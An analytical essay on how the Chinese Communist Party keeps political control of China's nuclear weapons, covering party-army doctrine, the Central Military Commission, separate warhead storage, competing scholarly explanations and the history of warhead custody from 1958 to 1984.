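# How the Chinese Communist Party controls China's nuclear weapons

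## The party's army and the problem of controlling nuclear weapons

China has had nuclear weapons since 1964. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) operates them. It is the army of the Chinese Communist Party, which founded it in 1927, twenty-two years before founding the People's Republic. The party holds that it commands the army, and it applies this rule most strictly to nuclear weapons. The land-based missile force takes its orders directly from the Central Military Commission (CMC), the small body through which the party's leaders command the military. For most of its history, the force has stored its warheads separately from its missiles. China's leaders face both the political problem of keeping the party in control of its army and a problem common to every nuclear state, which is to have weapons that will work when the leadership wants them and that nobody else can use.

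Chinese leaders decided in 1958 to develop a sea-based nuclear force, six years before China's first nuclear test in 1964. With that test, China adopted a policy of no first use, under which it would use nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack on it. In 1966 the leadership set up a land-based missile force called the Second Artillery, which it renamed the Rocket Force on 1 January 2016. These dates come from Cunningham (2019), *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*. The force has grown quickly in recent years. *Dancers at the Knife's Edge*, a study by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force think tank, counts at least eleven missile brigades added since 2015.

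### A party army

The doctrine predates the People's Republic. In December 1929 the Fourth Army of the Red Army, a forerunner of the PLA, held its ninth party congress at Gutian, in Fujian province. The army was little more than two years old. According to a 2014 article in the party journal *Seeking Truth*, summarised in Mulvenon's *Hotel Gutian*, the Fourth Army's two previous party conferences had seen "intense debate" over who should lead the troops and who should command them. Mao Zedong drafted the resolution that ended the debate. *On Correcting Mistaken Ideas in the Party* (Mao, 1929) discusses eight errors, among them "ultra-democracy", indiscipline and the habits of roving rebel bands.

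Mao's most lasting criticism at Gutian was of what he called the purely military viewpoint. Some officers held that military affairs and politics were separate or opposed, and that an army's only job was to fight. Mao answered that the Red Army existed to carry out the political tasks of the revolution, which included making propaganda, organising and arming the population, and setting up governments in the places it took. Many democracies regard an officer who stays out of politics and concentrates on his profession as the model of a soldier under civilian control, but at Gutian such an officer was considered a deviationist.

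Nine years later, during the war with Japan, Mao gave the doctrine its slogan. Mao (1938), in *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, argued from the China of the warlords, where whoever had an army had power. He mentioned a Hunan politician who had always insisted on being military governor as well as civil governor. Among parties without troops, the Progressive Party had to find one warlord patron after another, and the Youth Party got nowhere. It followed that the Communists needed an army, but also that the army was dangerous to them, because any general could use his troops to gain power within the party. Zhang Guotao (Chang Kuo-tao in the older spelling) was a recent example. He had led his own wing of the Red Army, set up a rival party leadership in 1935 and gone over to the Nationalists in the spring of 1938. That November, Mao told the Central Committee that Communists must fight for military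 power for the party and never for themselves, on the principle that "the Party commands the gun" and not the other way round.

The rule is therefore meant to guard against a commander who comes to treat his troops as his own. Nuclear weapons make such a commander far more dangerous, because a missile commander with working warheads could coerce the central government without the province and army that a warlord of the 1920s needed.

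Three institutions put this principle into practice. Each sizeable unit has a political commissar, equal in standing to the commander, who is responsible for the troops' loyalty, discipline and political education. Each also has a party committee, which includes both the commander and the commissar and settles important matters collectively before the commander carries out its decisions. The party also decides who is promoted, because its organs inside the army keep the files on officers and vet them. A commander who wanted to use his unit against the leadership would have to hide his intentions through years of vetting, then win over or get around the committee and a commissar whose job is to watch for disloyalty.

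All of this depends on people, who can fail. In November 2014 Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary and CMC chairman, took more than 420 generals and other senior military figures back to Gutian for a two-day meeting on political work. He gave them five instructions, starting with ideological commitment to party leadership, followed by recruiting and promoting reliable people, the campaign against corruption, and, fourth, readiness to fight. The meeting's cautionary example was Xu Caihou, a former CMC vice chairman who had confessed the month before to taking enormous bribes. Mulvenon recounts that Xu had sold promotions, reportedly a standard practice at every level of the army, so nearly everyone in the hall had taken part in the system that brought him down. Mulvenon concludes that an officer's chance of arrest depended on his connections and loyalties as much as on what he had done.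 The party relies on promotion to put trustworthy officers in sensitive posts, so when posts are for sale it cannot be sure whom it has put there.

### One commission with two names

The party and the state formally each have a CMC, but in practice the two have the same members. The state CMC's legal basis is two short articles of the 1982 constitution. In *PRC Constitution* (2018), NPC Observer's English translation of the text as amended that year, Article 93 directs the commission to lead the country's armed forces and gives its chairperson "overall responsibility" for its work. Article 94 makes the chairperson responsible to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and its standing committee.

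China's constitution gives the National People's Congress formal control over the Central Military Commission (CMC), but its rules for the commission are looser than those for the civilian government. The congress elects the CMC chair, chooses the other members on the chair's nomination, and can remove any of them. It also decides questions of war and peace, and its standing committee oversees the commission's work. Under Article 29, the armed forces belong to the people. However, the State Council, which is the cabinet, must report its work to the congress, while Article 94 places no such duty on the CMC chair. The premier may serve no more than two consecutive terms, a limit that Articles 93 and 94 do not apply to the chair. The State Council administers "the building of national defense" but does not command the armed forces.

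Neither article mentions the party, and the legal text is a poor guide to who holds power. The party's leadership decides who will chair the commission, and the congress then votes for that person. Xi holds the state presidency as well as his two party posts, but The Washington Times (2024), reporting on a US study of Chinese nuclear command, described the party's CMC as the organ with sole authority over nuclear launches. The party is also hostile to any suggestion that real authority should come from the state title. The press campaign before the 2014 Gutian meeting listed "nationalizing the military" as a subversive Western idea, along with constitutional democracy and removing the party from the army.

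The phrase "overall responsibility" is the legal basis for what Chinese officials call the chairman responsibility system. Under this system, the chairman has the final say on military matters, and the other members of the commission advise him but do not decide by vote. The constitution uses the same phrase for the premier and each minister, but it means more in the army, where party committees at lower levels are supposed to decide important matters together. Accounts differ on how far the chairman's authority extends to a nuclear launch, and there is no answer in published law. Cunningham found no public legal framework for China's nuclear command system.

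In 1967 the Central Military Commission (CMC) issued regulations that kept the missile force out of the ordinary chain of command by putting its development, deployments, movements and operations under the CMC's direct control. The army, navy and air force receive their operational orders through regional commands, but orders from the party's leaders to nuclear missile units do not pass through a regional commander.

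### Always and never

Specialists divide nuclear command into two requirements. Positive control is the assurance that the weapons will work whenever the leadership validly orders their use, even after an enemy has struck first. Negative control is the assurance that they will never go off otherwise, whether by accident, by mistake or through an unauthorized act. A state wants both, but many measures that strengthen one weaken the other.

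An imaginary country has ten missiles scattered over its territory, each with a 30 per cent chance of surviving a surprise attack, independently of the rest. If the warheads are already on the missiles, the chance that at least one armed missile survives is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent, so an enemy would be rash to attack. If all the warheads are instead in one mountain depot, a surviving missile is useful only if a warhead can reach it. If the depot and the roads out of it have a 50 per cent chance of surviving the same attack, the chance of any retaliation drops to about 49 per cent.

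Storing warheads in a depot, away from the missiles, also makes misuse much harder. A mutinous crew with an armed missile may have everything it needs to launch a nuclear attack. If the warheads are in a depot, the crew must also deceive or recruit the people who guard them. To take invented figures, if the yearly chance of a given crew attempting a launch is one in a thousand, and the chance of the guards giving up a warhead is one in a hundred, the combined yearly risk for that crew is one in a hundred thousand. Real crews and guards might not fail independently of one another, but separate storage would still lower the risk.

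Pre-delegation gives lower commanders advance permission to launch if they lose touch with the capital. It preserves the ability to retaliate after an attack that kills the leaders, but it puts the decision in more hands. An electronic lock that needs a code from above keeps the decision in few hands, but the code has to reach the unit before it can launch. Better communications come closest to avoiding this trade-off, because they help a genuine order arrive without giving anyone new authority to issue one. China has spent heavily on radio, cable, fibre-optic and satellite links, and the missile force's textbook provides for officers to carry orders to a unit in person if every link is down.

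When positive and negative control conflict, Cunningham argues, Chinese leaders have put negative control first. Her best evidence is that they kept storing warheads apart from missiles after the force had probably acquired technical locks. The locks should have made separate storage redundant, and separation leaves the force more exposed to a disarming first strike. The argument is good, but it depends on China having effective locks. Very little is known about them, and if they are weak or absent, separate storage is simply the country's main safeguard. Cunningham also finds no evidence that leaders have pre-delegated launch authority, which supports her argument. No first use makes this caution less risky, since a country that intends to fire only after absorbing an attack has less need to fire within minutes, though it still needs weapons that can survive the attack.

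Negative control usually means guarding against a technical fault, a false alarm or a deranged officer. In a party army it also means guarding against what Mao feared, a disciplined unit that obeys the wrong man. If a brigade launched on the orders of a general who had broken with the leadership, it would have done its military job correctly, but for the party this would be the worst failure imaginable. Commissars and vetting are meant to prevent this, and storing warheads in depots under a separate chain of command may serve the same purpose.

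### How outsiders know

China publishes almost nothing official about how it would order a nuclear strike, and foreign accounts draw on scattered material of uneven quality. Cunningham works mainly from textbooks for PLA officers, histories by officers and officials, and military newspapers. The newspapers are surprisingly informative. A 2014 report in the missile force's newspaper described the four separate computer networks at a brigade headquarters, one of them reserved for command. Other press reports included complaints that units put off exercises until their best people were available or the weather was good. Memoirs and official histories are useful on how the force began, but they were written long after the events and under censorship.

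Satellite images are the most independent evidence because they don't pass through Chinese editors. They show silos, garrisons, roads and tunnel entrances, but not who gives the order to open a tunnel. US government reports also draw on secret intelligence, which makes them better informed but harder to check. Work by American research institutes falls somewhere between the two. The warhead study published in March 2026 by the China Aerospace Studies Institute describes how the Rocket Force stores, tests, guards and moves its warheads, using public data according to The Washington Times (2026).

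Much of the literature relies on one book, *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, a 2004 textbook for missile officers. Copies marked "Top Secret" reached foreign libraries and specialists, and its sections on alert levels and command became standard references. Wortzel (2012), in *Nuclear Disinformation, or Reassuring Policy?*, found the book's availability suspicious. A retired US Army colonel who served two tours as a military attaché in China, he had very rarely obtained a top-secret Chinese document during his career, yet he could count about eight original copies of this one around Washington alone, with more on the American west coast and in Taiwan. It looked to him as though a publisher had shipped a case or two to bookshops in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

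Wortzel offered two explanations for the leak. The PLA, which would not discuss nuclear doctrine with Washington officially, might have leaked the manual to reassure foreigners that its doctrine was as modest as its diplomats claimed. Or the leak might have been disinformation, meant to encourage the United States to cut its nuclear forces and limit its missile defences while China built a much larger arsenal than it admitted. Official American figures put China's arsenal at about 400 warheads at the time, and Wortzel cited a Russian general's estimate of 1,600 to 1,800. He also found it odd that a top-secret manual matched an unclassified one, *The Science of Campaigns*, on force levels, readiness and no first use.

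Wortzel did not claim to have shown deception, and his evidence also fits more ordinary explanations. A textbook printed in quantity for many officers leaks more easily than a war plan, and two manuals from the same army might agree because both teach its doctrine. Still, his warning applies to more than warhead numbers. Anyone who wanted to present China as a restrained nuclear power would also have reason to overstate how tightly the leadership controls the weapons, and outsiders consult the book to learn about that control. Cunningham cites it directly for the lowest tier of the chain of command, the back-up communications, the automated command network, the units that handle warheads in the field, and the ability of headquarters to bypass a damaged level of command. The evidence on each point is stronger where a newspaper, a photograph or a later history agrees with the book. She takes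 the 1967 regulations from a different book, a 2016 history of the force's founding, though it also came from a Chinese defence publisher.

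## Three explanations of how the party keeps control

Scholars who work from this scattered evidence broadly agree that China's leaders reserve the decision to launch for themselves and that, for most of the missile force's history, they stored its warheads separately. Scholars differ over why, and the reason matters because it determines what would weaken the party's control. If leaders kept warheads apart out of political caution, they will give up the practice reluctantly. If they did so because a small retaliatory force did not need ready warheads, they will drop it once they need to launch quickly. If control has always depended on who held which post, where the warheads are stored may matter less than the loyalty of the officers guarding them.

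Cunningham supports the whole political-control explanation. The strategic explanation combines arguments from the Chinese scholars Wu Riqiang and Li Bin and the American scholars Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros, although Wu also supports part of Cunningham's case. The personal explanation has no single proponent and draws on Peter Feaver's work on command in new nuclear states and on *Imagined Enemies*, a 2006 book by John Lewis and Xue Litai about China's preparations for war.

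### Political control comes first

Early in the nuclear age, policymakers made three demands of nuclear weapons. The first two were "always" and "never", and the third, according to *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, was the highest level of civilian control, far stricter than for conventional weapons. In China the party leadership takes the place of elected civilians, and Cunningham argues that the leadership has put its own control over alerting and using the weapons ahead of the weapons' survival. She sees the same habit in how Chinese leaders handle non-nuclear strategic weapons, which strengthens her argument because fear of a nuclear accident cannot explain tight control of those weapons. A general unwillingness to let officers make decisions that could start or widen a war would explain both.

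Her main evidence is that separate storage continued after electronic locks had probably made it redundant. But separate storage was not redundant for leaders who worried about senior officers as well as crews, and this helps her case. A lock stops a crew that lacks the code, but not a crew that gets the code from a disloyal general, who could pass it on in seconds. Moving a warhead out of a mountain depot takes vehicles, guards and time, which gives the leadership a chance to notice.

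Wu, a Chinese scholar better known for a different argument, states this view most plainly. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu (2013) writes that Chinese leaders "always prioritize political control of nuclear weapons over the consideration of survivability". He points out that China could have made retaliation more certain by putting its forces on alert, but did not. The Belfer Center's announcement of his Harvard seminar, *Merits of Uncertainty*, describes China's nuclear philosophy in almost the same words.

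Cunningham also cites Fravel and Medeiros (2010), *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, for the leadership's habit of strict control. Fravel and Medeiros argue that China put up with a small and vulnerable arsenal for more than three decades because Mao and Deng Xiaoping, his eventual successor, thought a small arsenal was enough, and because the army lacked the expertise and the political freedom to argue for anything else. They do not claim that leaders chose control over survival.

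Two details in their article do support Cunningham. The 1987 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, the PLA's first comprehensive book on strategy since 1949, listed centralised control first among its four principles for nuclear forces. China had also developed a neutron bomb by the mid-1980s but never deployed it. This low-yield weapon would probably have been used against Soviet tank columns invading from the north, and Fravel and Medeiros suggest that China may not have deployed it because commanders in the field would have needed authority to fire it.

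If that was the reason, the choice not to deploy the neutron bomb is better evidence for political control than the depots. Leaders would have given up a weapon with an obvious military use against the enemy they feared most, to keep decisions about nuclear use in Beijing. But Fravel and Medeiros stress that the reason remains unclear, and leaders who saw no battlefield role for any nuclear weapon would also have chosen not to deploy this one.

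### A small force that could afford to wait

The strategic explanation begins with why Chinese leaders wanted nuclear weapons. Mao and Deng wanted them to deter a nuclear attack and resist nuclear blackmail, and neither planned to fight with them. Mao reportedly said in 1967 that once he had six atomic bombs nobody could bomb his cities. In 1983 Deng told the Canadian prime minister that if the superpowers wanted to destroy China, they would "suffer some retaliation". Fravel and Medeiros found no evidence that either man had worked out what a credible counter-attack would require.

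Chinese specialists have since developed these ideas more formally. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) describes the view of Sun Xiangli, a strategist at a physics institute in Beijing, that China's strategy is self-defensive and rests on no first use, a limited but effective force and support for disarmament. Wu reports that Li Bin, who joined China's delegation to the nuclear test-ban negotiations in 1996, prefers the term "anti-coercion" to "deterrence". Li has also argued that China had almost no deployed warheads under the counting rules of the American and Russian arms-control treaties. A country can accept such a low number if it expects to absorb an attack and work out who launched it before replying, rather than fire within minutes.

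In Wu's theory, "first strike uncertainty" is the chance that a country launching a disarming attack will suffer nuclear retaliation anyway. He lists four ways to make retaliation certain: build a very large arsenal, keep a very quiet submarine constantly at sea, hold missiles in silos ready to launch on warning (after sensors detect an attack but before it lands), or keep mobile missiles constantly on the move. In 2013 he judged that China was doing none of these and relied instead on concealment and some mobility, accepting that retaliation was possible but not certain. In his later *Living with Uncertainty*, he modelled nuclear exchanges with the Soviet Union in 1984 and with the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found China's ability to retaliate far from assured in every case.

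On this theory, separate storage weakens deterrence much less than it seems to. In the imaginary country with ten missiles and one depot, keeping the warheads in the depot cut the chance of retaliation from about 97 per cent to about 49 per cent. An attacker who needs near certainty would be deterred by either figure. Even if the depot and its roads had only a one in ten chance of surviving, the attacker would still run a risk of nearly 10 per cent. Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary whom Wu quotes, thought 5 per cent credibility was enough to deter the Russians, although he was referring to America's willingness to retaliate, not the survival of its missiles.

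Wu thinks the risk of retaliation must reach some threshold before it deters, and he looks to history to find it. In the late 1960s China had a few bombers and medium-range missiles, and neither Moscow nor Washington believed it could retaliate. By 1974 American intelligence judged that China had a modest but credible ability to strike back at the Soviet Union because it had about 25 DF-3s, liquid-fuelled mobile missiles that at first took at least four hours to prepare. Chinese leaders took about ten years longer to become confident in this ability, because they knew their units could not yet launch without technical help from outside.

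This is a serious challenge to Cunningham's argument. A choice shows what someone values only if they give something up to make it. If Chinese leaders believed that a handful of hidden missiles was enough to deter, they gave up very little by storing the warheads elsewhere, and the practice shows only that they preferred more control when it required little sacrifice. Wu combines the two explanations, arguing that leaders put political control first and could do so because they thought uncertain retaliation was enough. Leaders' priorities will therefore be properly tested only when an adversary becomes good enough at finding and destroying missiles that storing warheads separately seriously weakens deterrence.

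Scarcity is the other half of the strategic explanation, and a shortage of money is its least convincing form. Fravel and Medeiros note that defence took between 14 and 26 per cent of official government spending from 1967 to 1982, and that China could have mass-produced missiles it had already designed. It built them slowly instead. When the defence budget grew quickly in the late 1990s, the nuclear arsenal still grew only gradually.

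China was short of technology and trained people. Its liquid-fuelled missiles took hours to prepare, so keeping warheads attached would have saved little of that time. Communications relied mainly on radio links that a first strike could have cut. China had no early-warning system, so its leaders could not have launched before an attack landed, however ready the warheads were. Until the force changed its training in about 1980, it could not operate its missiles for half of every year, because new recruits replaced experienced soldiers and did not yet know the equipment.

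Expertise was just as scarce. The Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's main centre for research on strategy, had about 1,000 staff before the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval that Mao began in 1966. By 1969 its authorised strength was 300. The missile force did not open a research office at headquarters level until 1978, and the PLA probably produced no systematic study of how to use nuclear weapons until the mid-1980s. China may have relied on separate storage because nobody had the knowledge or the standing to design anything more complicated.

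The case against money as an explanation does not weaken this argument. Fravel and Medeiros show that China could have afforded more missiles, not that it had locks, fast-launching missiles and crews good enough to keep armed weapons safely on alert. The strategic explanation is weaker for later years. Once China had solid-fuelled missiles, which need no fuelling before launch, and probably locks as well, it had much less technical reason to keep warheads apart from missiles, yet it continued to do so.

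### Rules that depend on people

The personal explanation starts with the officers who have to obey the rules. Feaver, an American political scientist, gave the field its basic vocabulary. Reliable facts about new nuclear states were scarce, so his article *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* proposed a general framework for predicting how they would organise command. Three decades later, Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, still considered the frameworks of Feaver and Scott Sagan, another American political scientist, the most direct treatments of the subject.

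The main distinction is between assertive and delegative command. Under assertive command, political leaders keep the ability to use the weapons to themselves for as long as they can. Under delegative command, they pass it to military commanders early, sometimes in peacetime. Leaders who distrust their officers have reason to choose assertive command, while leaders who fear that an enemy could kill them in the first minutes of a war have reason to delegate. China is near the assertive end, since it keeps its warheads in depots and there is no sign that commanders have advance permission to launch.

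Vipin Narang, a political scientist who studies regional nuclear powers, thinks the two categories have misled people. In an interview published as the Institute for Security and Technology's *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority* (2019), he argues that command changes over time and that every state at some point hands over the ability to use its weapons, whether or not it hands over the authority.

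While China's warheads are in the depot, a missile brigade has neither the ability nor the authority to use them. When the leadership raises the alert level and sends the warheads out, the brigade gains the ability, but the authority stays in Beijing. The leadership then depends on officers to wait for an order, because they could physically launch without one unless locks on the warheads prevent it. Keeping warheads in the depot therefore protects the party's control less in a crisis than in calm periods. Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that systems which let lower commanders use weapons early in a crisis raise the risk of unintended escalation. A Chinese system that looks assertive in peacetime could move closer to that danger once the warheads leave the depot.

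The problem is worse if the leadership splits. Assertive and delegative command both assume a single leadership. A launch officer checks an order by tracing it back to the top. If two factions each claimed to speak for the CMC, orders from both would pass that check, and the depot commander would have to choose between them. China has no independent court that could settle the matter in time, and the party would not accept one.

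Lewis and Xue provide a historical case. Cunningham reports their claim that the missile force was explicitly included when Lin Biao, Mao's chosen successor, put the armed forces on alert in 1969. She adds that Lin's intentions remain unclear. Wu's account of the missile force in the same years shows that factional struggle reached into its leadership. Mao's 1938 doctrine assumed a danger of this kind, since Zhang Guotao had been a senior party leader as well as a commander when he set up his rival centre.

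The party's conduct also supports the personal explanation. Leaders who trusted regulations and locks to keep the weapons under control would have less need for commissars, vetting files and loyalty campaigns. When Xu Caihou and others sold promotions, as Mulvenon described, they damaged the part of the system that this explanation treats as most important, without moving a warhead or changing a regulation.

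This explanation can easily become too general, because every leader with nuclear weapons, including an American president, depends on officers who obey. To be useful, it has to predict something observable, namely that control weakens when the leadership divides or officers stop obeying, even if the depots, locks and written chain of command stay the same. If custody stayed firm through a serious split at the top, the rules would be helping to maintain control even without a united leadership.

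### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations predict much of the same Chinese behavior in quiet times, so testing them requires evidence from periods of change or strain. Five such tests are available.

| | Political control | Strategy and scarcity | Persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early design** | Leaders separate warheads from missiles on purpose, and keep them apart as the equipment improves. | Separation follows from slow missiles and untrained crews, and loosens as both improve. | Leaders entrust warheads to people they know, and change the arrangement when they stop trusting them. |
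| **Cultural Revolution** | Leaders shield the depot and the missile force from the factions, and custody holds. | The turmoil damages readiness much more than custody, because units can barely launch. | Custody holds only where the leaders agree and local officers obey them. |
| **Launch chain** | Only the top leadership can order a launch. No commander gets advance permission, even if an enemy could kill the leaders first. | The chain suits a slow reply to an attack. Leaders consider advance permission if they expect to lose contact with the force. | The effective order comes from whoever the officers obey, whatever the formal procedure. |
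| **Faster launch** | Leaders accept ready warheads late, in small numbers, and only with new ways to keep the decision in Beijing. | Leaders put warheads on missiles once the threat grows and the technology works. | Leaders start with the units whose commanders they trust, and watch those commanders more closely. |
| **Purges** | Leaders can replace commanders without loosening custody, because it does not depend on any one of them. | Purges affect readiness and equipment, and have little effect on control. | Control rises or falls with the loyalty and competence of the replacements. |

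The early design is the weakest test of these explanations, because leaders obsessed with control and leaders short of good missiles would both have put the warheads in a separate depot. Records of what leaders said at the time would be stronger evidence, as would the date when the technical reasons for separate storage no longer applied.

A move to faster launch would be a much better test of the explanations. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Modernizing Without Destabilizing* (2020), delayed retaliation gives leaders time to confirm a nuclear attack and establish who launched it and on what scale. Launch on warning would leave them very little time, even if China readied its missiles only during a crisis. Cunningham accepts that the choice of posture depends partly on whether leaders reorder their priorities. If they adopted a fast posture without new safeguards at the centre, the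 political-control explanation would be hard to defend.

The strategic explanation would not have this difficulty. Cunningham and Fravel (2015) warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* that threats to China's ability to retaliate could create strong pressure to expand the force or to launch on warning. Leaders who stored warheads separately from missiles because they could safely wait to retaliate would stop doing so when waiting became dangerous. Under the personal explanation, the main effect of preparing to launch faster is that more officers hold usable weapons and each has less time to question an order.

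Purges are harder to interpret, because under the personal explanation a purge could either strengthen or weaken control. The explanation makes a usable prediction only if it specifies in advance which posts matter. Removing an officer who bought fuel or built barracks should have little effect on control of the weapons, but removing several of the people between the CMC and the warheads would leave the leadership relying, at least for a time, on replacements it has had little chance to test.

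## Why missiles and warheads were first given to different units, 1958–1984

Officers began looking for places to store nuclear warheads in 1958, and tunnellers reportedly finished the first store in 1964, two years before the leadership created the Second Artillery, China's missile force. This sequence suggests that the warheads went to a separate organisation because no missile force yet existed. If so, the early split is poor evidence that leaders feared their own commanders. Their later decisions are better evidence, because they had several chances to give the store to the missile force and did not do so until about 1980.

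### The store came first

In 1958 Mao assigned a little-known infantry school in Shangqiu, Henan province, to survey sites for testing missiles and nuclear warheads and for storing the warheads. The school's commandant, Major General Jia Qianrui, and its director of student affairs, Hong Youdao, ran the storage survey.

China's first warhead store was in the north-western province of Qinghai, as was Factory 221, the centre of the country's early bomb-making, near the town of Haiyan. The store belonged to Base 22 (called Base 67 since 2017), one of three Bases under the National Defense Science and Technology Commission, which managed weapons development. Base 20, at Jiuquan in Gansu province, tested missiles, Base 21 ran the nuclear test site at Lop Nur in Xinjiang, and Base 22 looked after warheads. Within Base 22, Unit 8126 guarded the factory and Unit 8122 handled storage. This layout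 suggests that planners saw storage as the last stage of making a bomb and wanted it close to the people who designed and built the weapons.

The political explanation better fits the fact that the CMC supervised the store directly until 1965, when it passed the store to the defence science commission. Direct supervision by the country's highest military body is unusual for a depot, but in 1964 China had almost no warheads and a handful of senior men handled everything to do with them. The store also stayed close to the CMC's leadership after 1965, because Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who led the nuclear weapons programme, was also a vice chairman of the CMC.

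Some of what outsiders know about these units comes from veterans' compensation claims. The Taiwan Link (2009), a blog, reported that veterans of four units that tested, stored and maintained warheads in the 1960s and 1970s had made legal claims to the Chongqing city government over illnesses they linked to radiation. The storage units had all belonged to Base 22, which the blog traces to a security regiment numbered 8322. Veterans seeking compensation have a reason to exaggerate their exposure, but little reason to misstate which organisation they served in. Their claims are also independent of the official histories, which had to satisfy censors.

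### A missile force without the main warhead store

The leadership founded the Second Artillery on 1 July 1966, the party's official anniversary, about six weeks after the Cultural Revolution began. Base 22 stayed with the defence science commission, though this was the obvious time to put missiles and warheads under one commander.

There were practical reasons to keep the warheads separate from the missile units. The new force could barely operate its missiles, and the warheads were not yet finished military products. In October 1966 China launched a DF-2, a medium-range missile, with a live 12-kiloton warhead from Gansu to Xinjiang, over inhabited areas. The warhead exploded as planned. Nie later wrote that if it had gone off early, or come down outside the target area, the consequences would have been "too ghastly to contemplate". Scientists reportedly first tested the DF-3's warhead in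 1968 and that of the DF-5, an intercontinental missile, in 1976. While designs were still changing, people who had worked with the designers were best able to look after the warheads.

The Second Artillery was slow to acquire this knowledge. In 1991, more than a decade after it took over the store, analysts in its equipment department complained that the force had favoured missiles over the care of warheads. Launch battalions had too little training with live warheads, and few of the engineers responsible for reliability had ever inspected one. If this was still the case in 1991, a transfer in 1966 would have given warheads to people who hardly knew how to maintain them.

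The 1967 regulations put the missile force under the CMC's direct control. According to Cunningham, they set up a chain of command that ran from the CMC to the Second Artillery's headquarters, then to a missile Base, and then to a missile battalion. Keeping regional commanders out of this chain was urgent that year because in February the commander in Xinjiang had threatened to take over the Lop Nur test site by force unless Mao restrained the Red Guards, the young radicals of the Cultural Revolution.

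Base 22 answered to the CMC outside this chain, through the defence science commission, and the two routes met only at the top. A Second Artillery officer therefore had no authority over the people who kept the main stock of warheads, and to arm a missile without permission he would have had to persuade someone in another organisation to help. Leaders worried about disloyal commanders would have wanted this separation, but writing sensible rules for missile units and leaving control of the warhead store unchanged would have produced it without any such plan.

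The separation may also have been looser in practice. In October 1971, American intelligence analysts believed the central store was inside a ridge about 12 nautical miles from the Qinghai weapons complex, and that China probably used part of it to inspect and refit warheads. They could not tell whether China would keep its warheads there until a crisis or store them at the launch bases, which seemed to have places for checking warheads, fitting them to missiles and possibly storing them. They also noted that crews could bring warheads from a nearby store while other crews prepared the missiles. This supports the strategic explanation, in which missiles that were slow to prepare gained little from having their warheads already attached.

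The 1967 chain of command relied on the missile force to carry out the orders it received, which it could not yet do. According to Cunningham, Chinese strategists and missile officers generally agree that the Second Artillery could not launch nuclear weapons independently of other PLA units until 1984, eighteen years after its founding. The turmoil of the Cultural Revolution delayed the command system that the regulations called for. Some time after 1973, the CMC and the General Staff decided that the force should develop an automated system, but its engineers first had to deal with unreliable computers and find a way to enter Chinese text.

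Before 1984, a rebellious missile commander would have needed a warhead from one organisation and help with the launch from others. This dependence on outsiders was a safeguard, though nobody seems to have designed it as one. It disappeared as the force became more capable, and keeping warheads away from the missiles became more important to the party's control than it had been in the 1960s.

### The move to Shaanxi and the change of command

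By 1969 Jia and Hong, the officers who had carried out the 1958 survey, were moving the main store to Taibai County in Shaanxi province, in the Qinling mountains of central China. The published evidence does not establish why. The 1958 survey had listed Taibai as a reserve site, and engineers had completed a railway through the nearby mountains in 1961, so Jia and Hong may have been carrying out an old plan. Taibai was also further from the Soviet border, where Chinese and Soviet troops fought in 1969. The growing missile force may simply have needed a bigger store.

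Politics may also have contributed, because preparations to move began shortly after factional violence broke out in Qinghai in February 1967. A store near Factory 221 was close to workers and engineers who had split into rival camps. If this was the main reason, leaders were protecting the warheads from civilian radicals and quarrelling officials at least as much as from missile commanders. An isolated mountain protects a store from all of them and from Soviet bombers, so the choice of site does not show which danger mattered most.

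When leaders moved the warhead store hundreds of miles, they had another chance to hand the warheads to the Second Artillery, but they left the command arrangements unchanged. The Soviet threat gave them a reason to make the transfer, since a force that expects war has more need to control its own ammunition. But by then the purges of the Cultural Revolution had removed the missile force's first leaders, and a transfer amid such disorder would have been reckless even if leaders had favored it in principle.

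The Taiwan Link dates Base 22's transfer to the Second Artillery to the end of the 1970s, and other accounts give 1979 or 1980. The transfer put the missile units and the main warhead store under a single headquarters below the CMC for the first time. Launch brigades still did not receive their own warheads, and Base 22 has remained separate from the missile Bases through several reorganisations.

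The political explanation, in which leaders put their own control above everything else, does not easily account for the transfer. For the thirteen years before it, a disloyal commander of the Second Artillery could not order anyone to release a warhead from the main store. Afterwards he could at least try, and the officers who received the order would have been his own subordinates. The leaders may have compensated by other means, because after the Cultural Revolution the CMC had a dedicated communications network for managing warheads and directing nuclear strikes. The network could have let them check an order with the store directly, though outsiders do not know exactly how the CMC used it.

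The leadership relented around 1979, when both the political and the military reasons for withholding warheads from the missile force were weakening, so the timing does not show which reason had mattered. Mao had died in 1976 and the Cultural Revolution had ended, which reduced the risk of warheads falling to a faction. At about the same time, the missile force was improving its training and preparing to launch without outside help, which it would be able to do by 1984.

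### Locks on the warheads

A state can guard against misuse of its warheads by storing them separately from missiles or by building a lock into each warhead. For a nuclear warhead to explode, its firing circuits must receive power and set off the detonators around the core at almost the same instant. A technical use-control interrupts that process with a switch that closes only when someone enters the right code. The American version is called a permissive action link. A good lock sits so deep inside the warhead that anyone trying to bypass it would have to take the weapon apart, and it disables the warhead after a few wrong attempts. With a six-digit code and ten attempts, someone guessing at random has a one in 100,000 chance of opening the lock.

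A lock lets a crew hold a complete weapon that it cannot fire without a code. Locks therefore suit a country that wants armed missiles ready for quick use, but the code must reach the crew in wartime. China was poorly equipped to deliver it in the early 1980s. In October 1985, the Second Artillery was still testing a microcomputer that could process Chinese characters and transmit a commander's spoken instructions, and automated command did not reach all its units until about 1998. An enemy could have disarmed a locked force just by cutting its communications. Separate storage also requires an order to get through, but officers can carry that order by hand, and there is no secret code to protect.

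Chinese weapon scientists were nevertheless interested in locks. Cunningham dates their request for American help to the 1990s, but Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes an earlier one. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai with little-known ties to the bomb programme, invited Harold Agnew to China. Agnew was a former director of Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory that Hecker later ran. He agreed to come if he could see Lop Nur, and he visited it in 1982 as a private citizen. The Chinese asked him for help with permissive action links, and he took the request to Washington. Officials at the Department of Energy turned it down, saying that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it.

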